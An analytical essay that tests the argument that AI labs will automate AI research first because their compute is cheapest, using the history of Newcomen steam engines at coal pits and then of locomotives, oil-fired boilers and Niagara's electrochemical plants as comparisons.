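# Will AI research be automated first because compute is cheapest inside AI labs?

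## The argument and the terms needed to test it

AI research is the work of developing new AI models: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. AI companies hope to automate much of this work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). One reason AI research might be automated before other kinds of work is that AI companies run their own models at cost, while everyone else pays a marked-up price.

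The analogy is with the first practical steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It wasted so much fuel that it suited coal mines best. According to The Roots of Progress' *The Newcomen steam engine*, it burned small bits of coal from the mine that had little other use, so nobody had to haul fuel to it. This small, low-grade coal is called slack. The pithead is the surface of the mine, where coal is cheapest because nobody has yet paid to transport it.

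In *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) made an earlier comparison between AI and Newcomen's steam engine, with data in place of coal. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, and image recognition systems needed far more labelled pictures than people do. Large internet companies could profit from such inefficient methods because they had enormous amounts of data, much as coalfields had plenty of coal. There would never be enough data on rare diseases, so medicine resembled the Cornish tin mines, where by Lawrence's account the engine was too inefficient to be practical. He wanted an equivalent of James Watt's separate condenser, which roughly doubled the steam engine's efficiency and let it spread. The idea reached a wider public through a Guardian report, which Slashdot's *Why Data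 Is the New Coal* passed on.

Lawrence was explaining which fields could use machine learning at all, and made no forecast about AI research. Compute, meaning processing power from AI chips, is in one respect more like coal than data is. A company can train on the same data many times, but an hour of chip time spent on one job can't be used for another.

Another piece of the argument appears in the blog essay *The Shelf Life of Intelligence*, which contrasts a startup paying published rates for a model with OpenAI's own team, which runs the same model at cost. Nobody seems to have joined these pieces into a forecast about which work AI will take over first, so the full argument is a reconstruction:

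1. People adopt new and inefficient machines first where the machines' main input is cheapest.
2. Compute, the main input of AI, is cheapest inside AI labs.
3. The price of that input decides where automation goes.

Conclusion: labs will automate AI research before other employers automate their own work.

The premises support the claim that AI labs will automate work early, but not that this work will be AI research. Labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and support staff, who can all use the same cheap compute. The argument therefore needs another premise, that research is the work labs most want to automate. This is plausible, but it has nothing to do with the price of compute.

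### What "cheap" means

Labs use compute to train models, run experiments and perform inference, which means running a trained model to do work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these uses separately in its model of AI progress, because a shortage of any one could delay the others. An AI agent doing research uses inference to think and more compute to run experiments, so cheap inference would not help much if experiments limited progress.

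A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Some of them mainly rent their compute from other companies, so the "at cost" price of their compute can include those companies' profit.

The argument could use any of three prices. The list price is the published rate an outside customer pays for a model's output. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of output, which may be little more than the cost of electricity for a lab with idle chips. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use that the lab gives up, such as selling the compute to a customer.

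The analogy looks weakest on opportunity cost. Slack was nearly free at the pithead because hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and the higher price of coal elsewhere largely reflected the cost of moving it. Compute, by contrast, costs almost nothing to deliver. The gap between a lab's cost and its list price is mostly the lab's margin, which the lab gives up if it uses its chips internally when customers are waiting. The 2026 blog essay *why compute might get 10x more expensive* adds that smarter models earn more money from the same chips. If so, the opportunity cost of a lab's compute rises as its models become good enough to do research.

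### When a machine pays

A machine pays for itself when

(input used per task × price of the input) + equipment + supervision < cost of the labour or older machine it replaces.

With *q* for the input used per task, *p* for its price, *k* for equipment, *s* for supervision and *w* for the cost of what the machine replaces, the condition is *qp* + *k* + *s* < *w*. Rearranging gives the highest input price at which the machine still breaks even:

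*p*\* = (*w* − *k* − *s*) / *q*

A wasteful machine, such as Newcomen's engine, has a large *q* and therefore a low break-even price, so it pays only where its input is cheap. Making the machine more efficient, as Watt's condenser did, raises the break-even price, so it also pays where the input is more expensive.

Suppose an AI agent can do a task that a worker would be paid $150 to do. The agent uses 50 units of compute, and a person has to check the result. These figures are invented.

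| Cost of one task | Inside a lab | At an outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | $4 |
| Compute, 50 units | $50 | $200 |
| Equipment | $10 | $10 |
| Supervision | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $100 | $250 |
| Labour replaced | $150 | $150 |

The agent saves money in the lab but not at the firm. The difference in compute price determines who uses the agent only when the break-even price lies between the two prices, as it does here at $2 a unit. If the labour cost $600, the break-even price would be $11 and both employers would use the agent. If checking the output cost $140, equipment and supervision would use up the whole saving, and even free compute would not make the agent worthwhile. A better model that needed 20 units would break even at $5, so the outside firm would adopt it too.

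The lab's column also depends on which price of compute the lab uses. If customers would buy those 50 units at $4 each, running the agent costs the lab $200 in lost sales, so the lab does better to sell the compute and keep the worker.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models automation as a matter of degree. Making an AI system good at a task may be fairly cheap, while going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm stops where the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves, and people do what remains. The researchers applied this model to work that computer vision could in principle do, and found that a single firm would gain from automating tasks worth about 11% of the pay attached to such work. Most of that saving came from partial automation. In a model like this, cheaper compute would lead a lab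 to automate more of each task, but not necessarily all of it.

The same work contains a reason to doubt that labs would keep a large lead. When many firms share one AI system, they split the fixed cost of developing it, which sharply widens the range of work worth automating. A lab that sells its model to the whole economy gives outsiders much of that benefit, even if they pay list price.

### What it would mean to come first

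One measure of how far an occupation has been automated is the share of its tasks that AI does. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, since a shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI tools and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation. AI research may well be ahead of other occupations on this measure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI. But coding is only part of the job, and software engineers elsewhere have similar tools.

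Spending on AI per worker is a different measure, and cheap compute distorts it. With the invented prices above, a lab would have to use more than four times as much compute per worker as the outside firm before it spent more per worker. Measuring the amount of compute used avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute goes to internal inference, separately from training and from serving customers. They also propose reporting compute as a share of all research spending, but that share can rise just because training runs get bigger.

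The most demanding test is whether the work can continue without people. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, distinguishes three thresholds on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A field reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can make some progress, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. Farming shows how these thresholds differ from a count of automated tasks. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall to zero without people, so farming has not reached adequacy. She expects it to be hard to tell when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

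Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Research can be automatable without being automated, since, as they point out, people might keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. The definition leaves open whose cost counts, so at the prices in the example, a system could meet it inside a lab but not outside.

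These distinctions narrow the main disagreement about the order of automation. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* forecasts that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research, because researchers do much more than abstract reasoning. They also run long projects, coordinate with colleagues, operate complicated software and, in many fields, handle equipment. A system that could do all of this could also do many routine jobs. This argument is about replacing researchers entirely, so it could be right even if AI labs already give AI a larger share of their tasks than anyone else does.

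### Other reasons AI research might lead

If AI research is automated first, that would not show that cheap compute was the cause. At least four other explanations predict the same outcome, and they work through different parts of the adoption condition.

Labs pay their researchers high wages, which raises *w*, so automating an hour of their work saves a lot. If high wages are what leads to early automation, other well-paid computer work, such as quantitative trading, should be automated about as early, even though those firms pay list price for compute. If cheap compute is the reason, modestly paid office work inside a lab should be automated before the same work at other companies.

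Urgent need means that a developer stands to lose a lot by waiting. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect competition to drive developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike some of the effects. A lab under this pressure might use AI agents that cost more than its staff, and would keep using them if compute became more expensive, whereas a lab that automated because compute was cheap would cut back. Urgency also fits the steam engine, which is a problem for the analogy. *AI is the Modern Steam Engine* (2026), a blog post, attributes the early success of mine pumping to "cheap fuel + urgent need", and The Roots of Progress stresses that Britain's growing demand for coal meant pumping more water than horses could manage. Colliery owners had both the cheapest fuel and a pressing reason to buy an engine,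 so their choice alone cannot show which mattered more.

Some tasks suit AI better because they need less compute, less supervision or both. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports especially strong performance on software engineering (SWE) that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. A lot of AI research consists of such work. If this explains the order of automation, programming should come first everywhere, including at companies that pay list price, and labs should automate coding well before they automate the choice of what to study. Cheap compute, by contrast, gives labs their largest advantage in tasks that use a lot of compute for each dollar of labour saved, whether or not the results are easy to check.

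Finally, labs have better access to models. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often use new models before the public can, so for a while outside firms can't buy access to the same models at any price. Lab staff also know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and they develop and test new models on their own work, which is AI research. If early access explains the lead, the lead should shrink soon after a model's release, even if the price gap stays the same, though the advantage from familiarity might fade more slowly. If cheap compute explains the lead, a release should change little, and the lead should shrink when list prices fall or when models need less compute per task.

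## Where Newcomen engines were built and what coal cost there

The design of Newcomen's engine made it waste fuel and limited it to one kind of work, so separating the effect of cheap fuel from that of flooded pits requires some knowledge of how the engine worked.

### How the 1712 engine worked

The engine had a boiler, an upright cylinder open at the top, and a heavy beam that rocked on a pivot. A piston in the cylinder hung from one end of the beam, and the pump rods hung from the other. Each stroke went like this:

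1. A valve opened and steam from the boiler filled the cylinder under the piston. The steam was barely above atmospheric pressure. It was the weight of the pump rods, pulling down their end of the beam, that raised the piston.
2. The valve closed and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed, which left a partial vacuum.
3. The air above the piston pushed it down into the vacuum. The beam tipped and the pump rods rose, lifting water out of the mine. Then the steam valve opened again.

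The engine Newcomen built near Dudley Castle in 1712 had a cylinder 21 inches across. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, it made 12 strokes a minute and raised 10 gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet with each stroke, or about 5.6 horsepower. It may have run more slowly. Rolt and Allen (1977), in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*, explain that Newcomen thought a boiler's steam output depended on how much water it held, when it depends on the area the fire heats. His first boilers were tall and weak, and a float delayed the cold jet until enough steam had built up for another stroke.

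The larger waste was in the cylinder, which had to be hot in step 1 and cold in step 2. The jet of water that condensed the steam also cooled the metal walls. On the next stroke, fresh steam condensed against the cold walls, and the boiler had to supply extra steam to reheat them before the cylinder could fill. Part of the coal burned for each stroke therefore went to reheating the cylinder instead of lifting water.

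Engineers reduced this waste in stages. John Smeaton, who took up the problem in about 1767, improved the proportions of the engine's parts without adding new ones, which raised the work done per bushel of coal by nearly half, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). James Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. The Cornish engine, which Richard Trevithick first built in 1812, combined Watt's arrangement with high-pressure steam.

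The usual measure of efficiency was "duty", which Pole defines as the number of pounds an engine lifted one foot by burning one bushel of coal. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour. If a bushel weighs 84 pounds, an engine with a duty of *D* million therefore burns 84 × 1.98 / *D* pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) gives 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for early Newcomen engines, 30 for later ones and 17.6 for Smeaton's. The figure of 30 agrees with Smeaton's 1769 survey of fifteen engines around Newcastle, for which Pole reports an average duty of 5.59 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal. Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.57 million in 1793, according to an account that Pole thinks reliable though it was not officially verified. Alessandro Nuvolari's thesis chapter *The Development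 of Steam Power Technology* gives about 42 million for the Cornish engine in an 1825 trial.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 3.7 | 45 lb |
| Newcomen, Newcastle average, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 lb |
| Newcomen as improved by Smeaton | 9.5 | 17.6 lb |
| Watt, Cornish average, 1793 | 19.6 | 8.5 to 9.5 lb |
| Cornish, trial of 1825 | 42 | 4 to 4.5 lb |

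The ranges in the last two rows allow for a heavier Cornish bushel of up to 94 pounds. Over a little more than a century, the coal needed for a given amount of pumping fell by about nine-tenths. This quantity is *q* in the break-even formula *p*\* = (*w* − *k* − *s*) / *q*, so if the other costs had stayed the same, the coal price at which an engine broke even would have risen about tenfold.

### Where the engines were

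Most of what historians know about where the engines were comes from a survey that John Kanefsky and John Robey published in 1980. They recorded the year, design, county and industry of every engine they could trace in eighteenth-century Britain, 2,191 in all, and Kanefsky's updated list has 2,279. The survey counts some engines twice because their owners moved them, and it misses small engines that left no trace. It gives the year each engine was built but not how long it ran.

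Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain*, used the updated list. They count 97 engines of Newcomen's type, including a few of Thomas Savery's earlier design, for 1700–1733, another 442 for 1734–1774 and 616 for 1775–1800. In that last period Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, added 479 of their own. The totals for the counties with the most engines show a clear difference between the two designs:

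| County | Newcomen engines to 1800 | Watt engines to 1800 | Notable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland | 163 | 20 | collieries |
| Durham | 103 | 18 | collieries |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 100 | 22 | wool mills, collieries |
| Lancashire | 85 | 74 | cotton mills |
| Cornwall | 75 | 56 | copper and tin mines |
| Shropshire | 74 | 44 | ironworks |
| London | 44 | 77 | waterworks, breweries |

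Northumberland and Durham, the major coalfield of the north-east, had 23% of all the Newcomen engines but only 8% of the Watt engines. London, far from any coalfield, had more Watt engines than any other place in the table.

Kanefsky's database lists 22 engines for 1750, a few of them with approximate dates. Fifteen were at collieries, three at Cornish tin and copper mines, two at Derbyshire lead mines, one at a London waterworks and one at a country house. All 22 pumped water.

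### What coal cost

Coal is heavy for its value, and before canals and railways only carts and packhorses could move it inland, so its price rose quickly with distance from the pit. Places on the coast or a navigable river could get it more cheaply by water, though until 1830 the government taxed coal that travelled by sea. The economist J. R. McCulloch, whom Pole quotes, put the tax at half the price the colliery owner received.

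Around 1800, a ton of coal cost 6s 4d in the cheapest of the 41 counties for which Nuvolari and colleagues had prices, and 46s 8d in the most expensive, more than seven times as much. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence.) The average was about 16s 9d. These prices are for saleable coal, but a colliery engine could burn slack, which cost its owner almost nothing.

An engine that did the same work as the one at Dudley Castle, 5.6 horsepower around the clock, would burn about 650 tons of coal a year at the fuel efficiency Smeaton found at Newcastle in 1769. Horses were the obvious alternative, and the same pumping would take 17 of them if each could supply a full horsepower for eight hours a day. The cost of keeping a horse varied, so the last column gives the yearly cost per horse at which the engine's coal bill equals the cost of keeping all 17.

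| Coal | Yearly coal bill | Break-even cost of one horse |
|---|---|---|
| Slack with no buyer | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Cheapest county, 6s 4d a ton | £206 | £12 a year |
| Average county, 16s 9d a ton | £543 | £32 a year |
| Dearest county, 46s 8d a ton | £1,517 | £89 a year |

Few horses could work that hard, and a larger team would make the engine look better in every row. The example leaves out the cost of building, repairing and staffing the engine, which would make it look worse in every row. It also combines coal prices from about 1800 with an efficiency from 1769, and an engine from 1712 would have burned 50% more coal. Still, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive counties is about £1,300, enough that the engine could easily be cheaper than horses for an owner with coal on site and more expensive for an owner far from coal.

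*The Development of Steam Power Technology* reports that a syndicate also charged engine owners royalties of up to £350 a year until the patent expired in 1733. That maximum is more than the whole coal bill in the cheapest county. Collieries bought engines even though, at those burning slack, the licence could easily have cost more than the fuel.

Kitsikopoulos (2023) concludes in *The Cost of Alternative Power Sources in the Late Eighteenth Century* that the Newcomen engine was cheaper than horses but cost more to run than water and wind, which had very low running costs. The best site for an engine was therefore a place with cheap coal, a lot of water to raise and no convenient stream to drive a wheel. Many collieries met all three conditions, so a map of the engines can't show how much each condition mattered.

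### Cheap fuel, need and fit

Nuvolari and colleagues come closest to separating the effects statistically. They compared the number of engines built in each county between 1775 and 1800, using a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely from place to place. In simplified form, their model for Newcomen engines is

log(expected number of engines) = constant − 0.119 × coal price in shillings + effects of other factors.

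The other factors include the county's coal output, water wheels, blast furnaces, cotton and wool mills, population and number of patents for steam technology. With these held constant, each extra shilling per ton of coal is associated with about 11% fewer Newcomen engines, and ten extra shillings with about 70% fewer. Nuvolari and colleagues express the effect as 0.7 fewer engines per extra shilling. For Watt engines, the estimated effect of price is close to zero and not statistically significant.

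Coal output is the model's closest measure of how much drainage the collieries needed. It matters about equally for both designs, since a county that mined a million more tons a year would have about twice as many engines of either kind. So the need for pumping seems to have brought engines of both types, while cheap coal specifically favoured the wasteful one. This is good evidence that price had its own effect, because a pit needs the same amount of drainage whichever engine is used.

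The result has limits. When the researchers simply split all 84 counties by whether coal was cheap or dear, the dear-coal counties had 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines. Nuvolari's *The Development of Steam Power Technology*, which used a simpler version of the model, attributed the shortfall in Watt engines mainly to remote rural counties that had little use for steam power. More importantly, the data cover 1775–1800, when the Newcomen engine was over sixty years old and had a rival. They show which engine people preferred at different coal prices, but not why collieries led in the 1710s and 1720s.

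The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that someone building a new pumping engine should have chosen Watt's wherever coal cost more than 5s 10d a ton, and that someone who already had a Newcomen engine should have replaced it with Watt's above 11s 3d. Even in the cheapest county, coal cost 6s 4d a ton, which was above the lower threshold. Yet builders put up more Newcomen than Watt engines in those years.

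Slack is probably a large part of the answer, since a colliery that burned it paid far less than the county price. Skills and supply also mattered. Local millwrights could build a Newcomen engine, and Nuvolari and colleagues found more Newcomen engines in counties whose residents held more steam patents. Warwickshire and Staffordshire had far more of the early engines than their share of coal production would suggest. The historian Michael Flinn's explanation was that Stonier Parrot and George Sparrow, the most active licensed engine builders, were based there. Being near people who understood the engine may have mattered as much in those counties as the coal.

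The Newcomen engine's motion limited its use more than the price of coal did. The engine did work only on the piston's downward stroke, and in uneven jerks, which was good enough for pumping but useless for spinning thread. About a third of the engines in the 1750 list were outside collieries, but they too were used only to move water. When ironworks in Shropshire began to use engines in the 1740s, they used them as pumps to help keep their water wheels turning in dry months. Lancashire had cheap coal throughout the century, but its cotton manufacturers did not drive machinery with steam until the 1780s, partly because large cotton mills were themselves new and partly because no engine could yet turn their machines.

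### Cornwall

Cornwall had no coal, so ships brought fuel for its copper and tin mines from South Wales. The mines needed pumps as badly as any in England, and the Newcomen engine succeeded there, which suggests that cheap fuel was not essential. The first Newcomen engine may even have been built in Cornwall. Nuvolari and colleagues think it highly likely that Newcomen put one up at Wheal Vor, a tin mine, in 1710, two years before the engine at Dudley Castle. Pole says only that an engine was working at Wheal Vor shortly before 1714.

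The price explanation fits the next quarter of a century well. Pole knew of only one more Cornish engine from those years, at Wheal Fortune in 1720, and he cites a local writer, William Pryce, as reporting a single engine in the county in about 1740. Pole attributed the scarcity to the tax on sea-borne coal, which came to nearly £350 a year on the coal for one engine. With coal so expensive, running the engines would have cost more than the mines' profits.

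In 1741 Parliament refunded the tax on coal that Cornish mines burned in their engines. Pole, again relying on Pryce, reports that the mines built more than sixty new engines within 36 years and later rebuilt or enlarged over half of them as they dug deeper. When Smeaton visited in 1770, he took notes on eighteen large engines, eight of them with cylinders at least 60 inches across. This is the best test of the price explanation because the mines were already flooding before 1741 and the engine was the same machine afterwards, so the main change was the cost of fuel.

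It is an imperfect test because the patent had expired eight years earlier, ending royalties that could be as high as the tax. After that, construction sped up across the country, from about 4 engines a year before 1734 to 11 a year over the next four decades. Cornwall's increase was much steeper if Pryce's count is right. But Nuvolari and colleagues find that Cornish mines had already adopted engines "in some numbers" by 1733. The two accounts may be compatible, since Kanefsky's list covers engines built while Pryce counted engines in the county, and owners could have abandoned several by 1740. If so, the tax may have stopped mines from running engines more than from trying them.

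Coal was still expensive after the refund. Every large Cornish engine burned about £3,000 of it a year, and in many mines the bill was high enough to cancel out the profits. Mines paid it because they would otherwise have had to leave valuable ore under water. In the adoption condition *qp* + *k* + *s* < *w*, they had a high *p* but also a very high *w*. Neil Lawrence describes the Cornish tin mines as places where Newcomen's engine was too inefficient to be practical, which therefore fits the years before 1741 much better than the years after. The Cornish example is also a reason for caution about the forecast for AI labs, because employers who pay list price for compute may still automate early if the work is valuable enough.

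Newcomen engines spread faster in Cornwall than in the coalfields once Cornish mines began to buy them in quantity. Nuvolari and colleagues fitted S-shaped growth curves to the number of engines in each county. They estimated that going from 10% to 90% of the eventual total took 42 years in Cornwall, 70 in Northumberland and 75 in Durham.

Expensive coal had a more lasting effect on the kind of engine Cornwall used. Even before Watt, Cornish owners probably took more care to save fuel than collieries did. Two Newcomen engines at Poldice mine had a duty of about 7 million in 1778, against the 5.6 million that Smeaton had found at Newcastle, although a heavier Cornish bushel could explain part of the gap. The Poldice trial was meant to set a standard for comparison with Watt's engines, because Boulton and Watt charged according to the coal their customers saved. This arrangement was worth a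 lot in Cornwall but very little at a colliery burning slack.

The first Watt engine in Cornwall dates from 1777. Within six years, Watt reported that only one Newcomen engine was left in the county. Northumberland had twice as many Newcomen engines as Cornwall but adopted fewer than half as many of Watt's. Nuvolari attributes the slow uptake there to cheap coal.

Average efficiency had fallen to 15.8 million when a committee measured Watt engines in Cornwall in 1798, and individual results ran from about 6 million to more than 27 million. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers could try high-pressure steam, which Watt had opposed for fear of boiler explosions. In Trevithick's engine of 1812, high-pressure steam entered the cylinder and the valve closed early, sometimes after a tenth of the stroke. The trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way without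 any more fuel.

Arthur Woolf, Trevithick's main rival, designed an engine that expanded steam in one cylinder and then again in a second. In 1825 the Wheal Alfred mine installed one engine of each design, and both reached a duty of about 42 million. Woolf's cost more to build and maintain, so Cornish mines settled on Trevithick's. Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* links Cornwall's progress to its expensive coal. It also describes the monthly reports on engine performance that began in 1811 and let engineers compare designs.

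The inefficient Newcomen engine found its largest market among users with the cheapest fuel, but much of the work that made it efficient took place where fuel was expensive. If AI followed the same course, the strongest pressure to use compute more efficiently would come from people who pay a high price for it. They could include a lab's own staff, if they have to compete with paying customers for chips.

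### From mines to factories

About seventy years passed between the Dudley Castle engine and the first regular use of steam to drive factory machinery. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) attributes the change to Watt's improvements in fuel efficiency, a surge in the cotton industry's demand for power, and engines that could produce rotary motion.

In 1780 James Pickard patented an engine with a crank and flywheel, which turned the beam's rocking into rotation. Watt could not use the crank without infringing the patent, so he designed gears to do the same job. In 1782 he patented a double-acting engine, in which steam pushed the piston in both directions. This roughly doubled the power from a cylinder of a given size and made the motion much more even. By one count, Boulton and Watt had built 496 engines by 1800, and 62% of them were rotary.

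Factories did not strictly need an engine as efficient as Watt's. From the 1780s some cotton mills ran on modified Newcomen engines. Their motion was unsteady, but new designs in the early 1790s partly solved this problem. Many of these mills were in Lancashire and Nottinghamshire, where coal was cheap. Efficiency mattered more in places such as London and the rest of the south-east. The region had almost no Newcomen engines outside London, but it did buy some of Watt's.

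Boulton's salesmanship helped too. He and Watt built engines for the Albion Mills, a very large flour mill in London, partly as an advertisement. The mill lost money, but it interested brewers and textile manufacturers in steam. The firm also gave distant customers printed instructions for putting up and running their engines, and standardised the horsepower so that manufacturers could estimate what size of engine they needed. A common rule was one horsepower per 100 cotton spindles. Counties took an average of 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual number of Newcomen engines, and 18 years for Watt engines. Nuvolari and colleagues credit this difference to the firm's national marketing as well as its engine's efficiency.

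Steam power was still far from universal in 1800. Economic historians now think it added only modestly to British productivity until at least the 1830s, and they disagree about how much manufacturers outside cotton used it before 1870. High-pressure steam also spread slowly beyond Cornwall, except in simpler, less fuel-efficient engines such as those in early locomotives. Factories began to save fuel with high-pressure steam only in the mid-1840s, when William McNaught found a way to add a small high-pressure cylinder to existing engines.

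By then the best of these two-cylinder engines cost a little under £15 a year for each horsepower, according to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*. Water power was still cheaper, but the difference had become trivial. Steam overtook water in total horsepower from the second third of the century, more than 120 years after Newcomen built his first engines. Many of the later buyers chose steam because they could put an engine where there was no river to turn a wheel.

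## Where other new technologies were first adopted

One engine is not enough to establish a pattern, so this section covers eight other technologies: steam locomotives, electrochemical plants, oil-fired boilers, integrated circuits, solar cells, machine tools, chip-design software and industrial robots. Each is a useful comparison because it needed an expensive input or component and there are records of who used it first. In some cases the first users had an unusually cheap input. In others they paid a very high price because every alternative was worse, or they had made the technology themselves.

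### Coal, waste oil and water power

The adoption of locomotives seems to have followed the same pattern as that of Newcomen's engine. Richard Trevithick ran one at a Welsh ironworks in 1804 and then gave up on the idea. In 1812 John Blenkinsop, who managed Middleton Colliery near Leeds, ordered locomotives to haul its coal into the town. Locos in Profile's *Pre-1825 Locomotives* attributes his decision to the war with France, which had pushed up the price of horse fodder, and to a colliery having fuel "readily available on site".

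The rising cost of horses can explain why several collieries tried locomotives in the 1810s. Coal had always been cheap at collieries, so its price doesn't explain the timing. According to *The Rail Revolution* (2022), oats cost at least 50% more in that decade than in the 1790s, and the army was competing for horses. Christopher Blackett, who owned Wylam colliery near Newcastle, had already obtained a locomotive in 1804, but he used it as a stationary engine because he realised that his wooden rails would not bear its weight. In the 1810s he tried again on iron rails. The first engine he tried on them was too weak, and the second kept breaking the track until his builders spread its weight over eight wheels.

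Cheap coal may still explain why locomotives were developed at collieries. *Early Railways in England* (Gwyn and Cossons, 2017) describes many lines that connected market towns or served farms, quarries and factories long before 1830. Yet nearly all locomotive development in the 1810s and 1820s took place in the northern coalfields, so having a track was evidently not enough. But colliery lines probably also carried more freight than most, which would have made an engine worth more there whatever fuel it burned.

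Locomotives left the coalfields mainly because they were fast. The early colliery engines were slow (Blenkinsop's went at three miles an hour) and saved money only by replacing horses. In 1824 an article in *Mechanics Magazine* pointed out that a horse moving at twelve miles an hour used all its strength to carry itself and could pull nothing. Canal boats were also hard to pull quickly, because the drag of the water rose with the square of their speed. At two and a half miles an hour, a given force could move almost four times as much by canal as by rail, but at thirteen and a half the railway had an even larger advantage. John Birkinshaw's wrought-iron rails of 1820 could carry heavier engines without breaking. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and carried 445,000 passengers the next year, and by 1837 Britain had a thousand miles of track.

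Oil-fired boilers are a better example of cheap fuel determining who adopted a technology first. Refineries at Baku, on the Caspian Sea, turned only 25% to 30% of their crude oil into kerosene for lamps, leaving the rest as a heavy residue. Charles Marvin reports in *The Region of the Eternal Fire*, a travel book of the 1880s, that this residue never cost more than half a crown (2s 6d) a ton at Baku. The Russian shore of the Caspian had neither coal nor wood, and imported anthracite sometimes cost £5 a ton, forty times as much. In 1870, after inventors had worked out how to blow the oil into a furnace as a fine spray, the steamer *Iran* began burning it, and was the first on the Caspian to do so successfully for years.

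Steamers burned oil residue less efficiently at Baku, where it was cheaper, than on the Volga, much as colliery engines burned coal less efficiently than Cornish ones. A ton of residue could do the work of three tons of coal in an economical furnace, but shipowners at Baku were satisfied if it did the work of one. On the Volga, where the price included the cost of shipping the fuel upriver, the best merchant steamers burned about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour. Marvin gives 11 to 17 pounds as normal for the most common type of burner.

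Railways farther from the oilfields had to wait for the price to fall. The line from Tsaritsin, on the Volga, to Grazi tested oil in its locomotives in 1874 and gave up because the fuel was too expensive. Ten years later Thomas Urquhart, in *On the Use of Petroleum Refuse as Fuel in Locomotive Engines*, reported that he had converted a hundred of the line's engines. His figures for goods trains in 1883 are detailed enough to calculate a break-even price:

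| Per train-mile | Coal | Oil residue |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 69.8 lb | 43.2 lb |
| Cost of fuel | 10.2d | 5.5d |
| Implied price per ton | 27s 4d | 23s 9d |

At 44s a ton, or about 0.24 pence a pound (10.2 ÷ 43.2), oil would have cost as much per mile as coal. Urquhart paid little more than half that, though still over nine times the highest price at Baku. By the 1880s oil was below its break-even price over a large part of southern Russia. Froom, in *Oil Burners as Used on the River Volga*, counted 340 oil-burning steamers on the river in 1886 and 688 in 1890.

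Britain had a good chance to be the first to adopt oil as a fuel. In 1864 engineers at Woolwich Dockyard tested a furnace that burned waste oil, which until then had been worthless. According to Marvin, as soon as people saw that there might be demand for the oil, its price rose so much that it could not compete with coal. Waste oil had been cheap only because nobody else wanted it, and the same is true of a lab's idle chips.

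Oil had to offer something besides a low price before countries with plenty of coal would switch. Congress paid for a US Navy trial in 1866, and the experts recommended staying with coal. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Petroleum and Sea Power* quotes Admiral George Preble, who saw no advantage except a small saving in bulk and weight. Urquhart himself doubted that oil would ever suit ordinary English railways. Dahl's *Naval Innovation* (2001) explains that coal was still the Royal Navy's main fuel in 1911, although submarines and destroyers already used oil. The Admiralty then wanted battleships that could reach 25 knots, at least four knots faster than was possible at the time, and only oil could provide the power. Britain had no oil of its own, so the government bought a controlling share of an oil company to secure a supply. Every navy had switched to oil by the Second World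 War.

Electrochemical factories at Niagara Falls are a more complicated case. The Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later called Alcoa, made aluminium by passing a strong current through a molten bath of ore. According to the magazine Advanced Materials & Processes (2014), it signed the first industrial contract for Niagara's hydroelectric power in 1893 and had a plant running there in 1895. The Carborundum Company, which made an abrasive in electric furnaces, moved there from Pennsylvania. The power company owned more than a square mile of land beside its generators. *Distribution of the Electrical Energy from Niagara Falls* describes its plan to sell electricity so cheaply that manufacturers could afford to abandon their old plants and move.

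The low price made sense because the electricity had few other buyers. Nobody yet knew how well it could be sent over long distances, and Financial History (2024) notes that customers beside the falls made the project less dependent on solving that problem. The first long-distance transmission was in November 1896, to Buffalo, more than twenty miles away, according to Hagley. For about a year before that, Niagara's power was much like slack coal at the pithead, with few buyers except those nearby.

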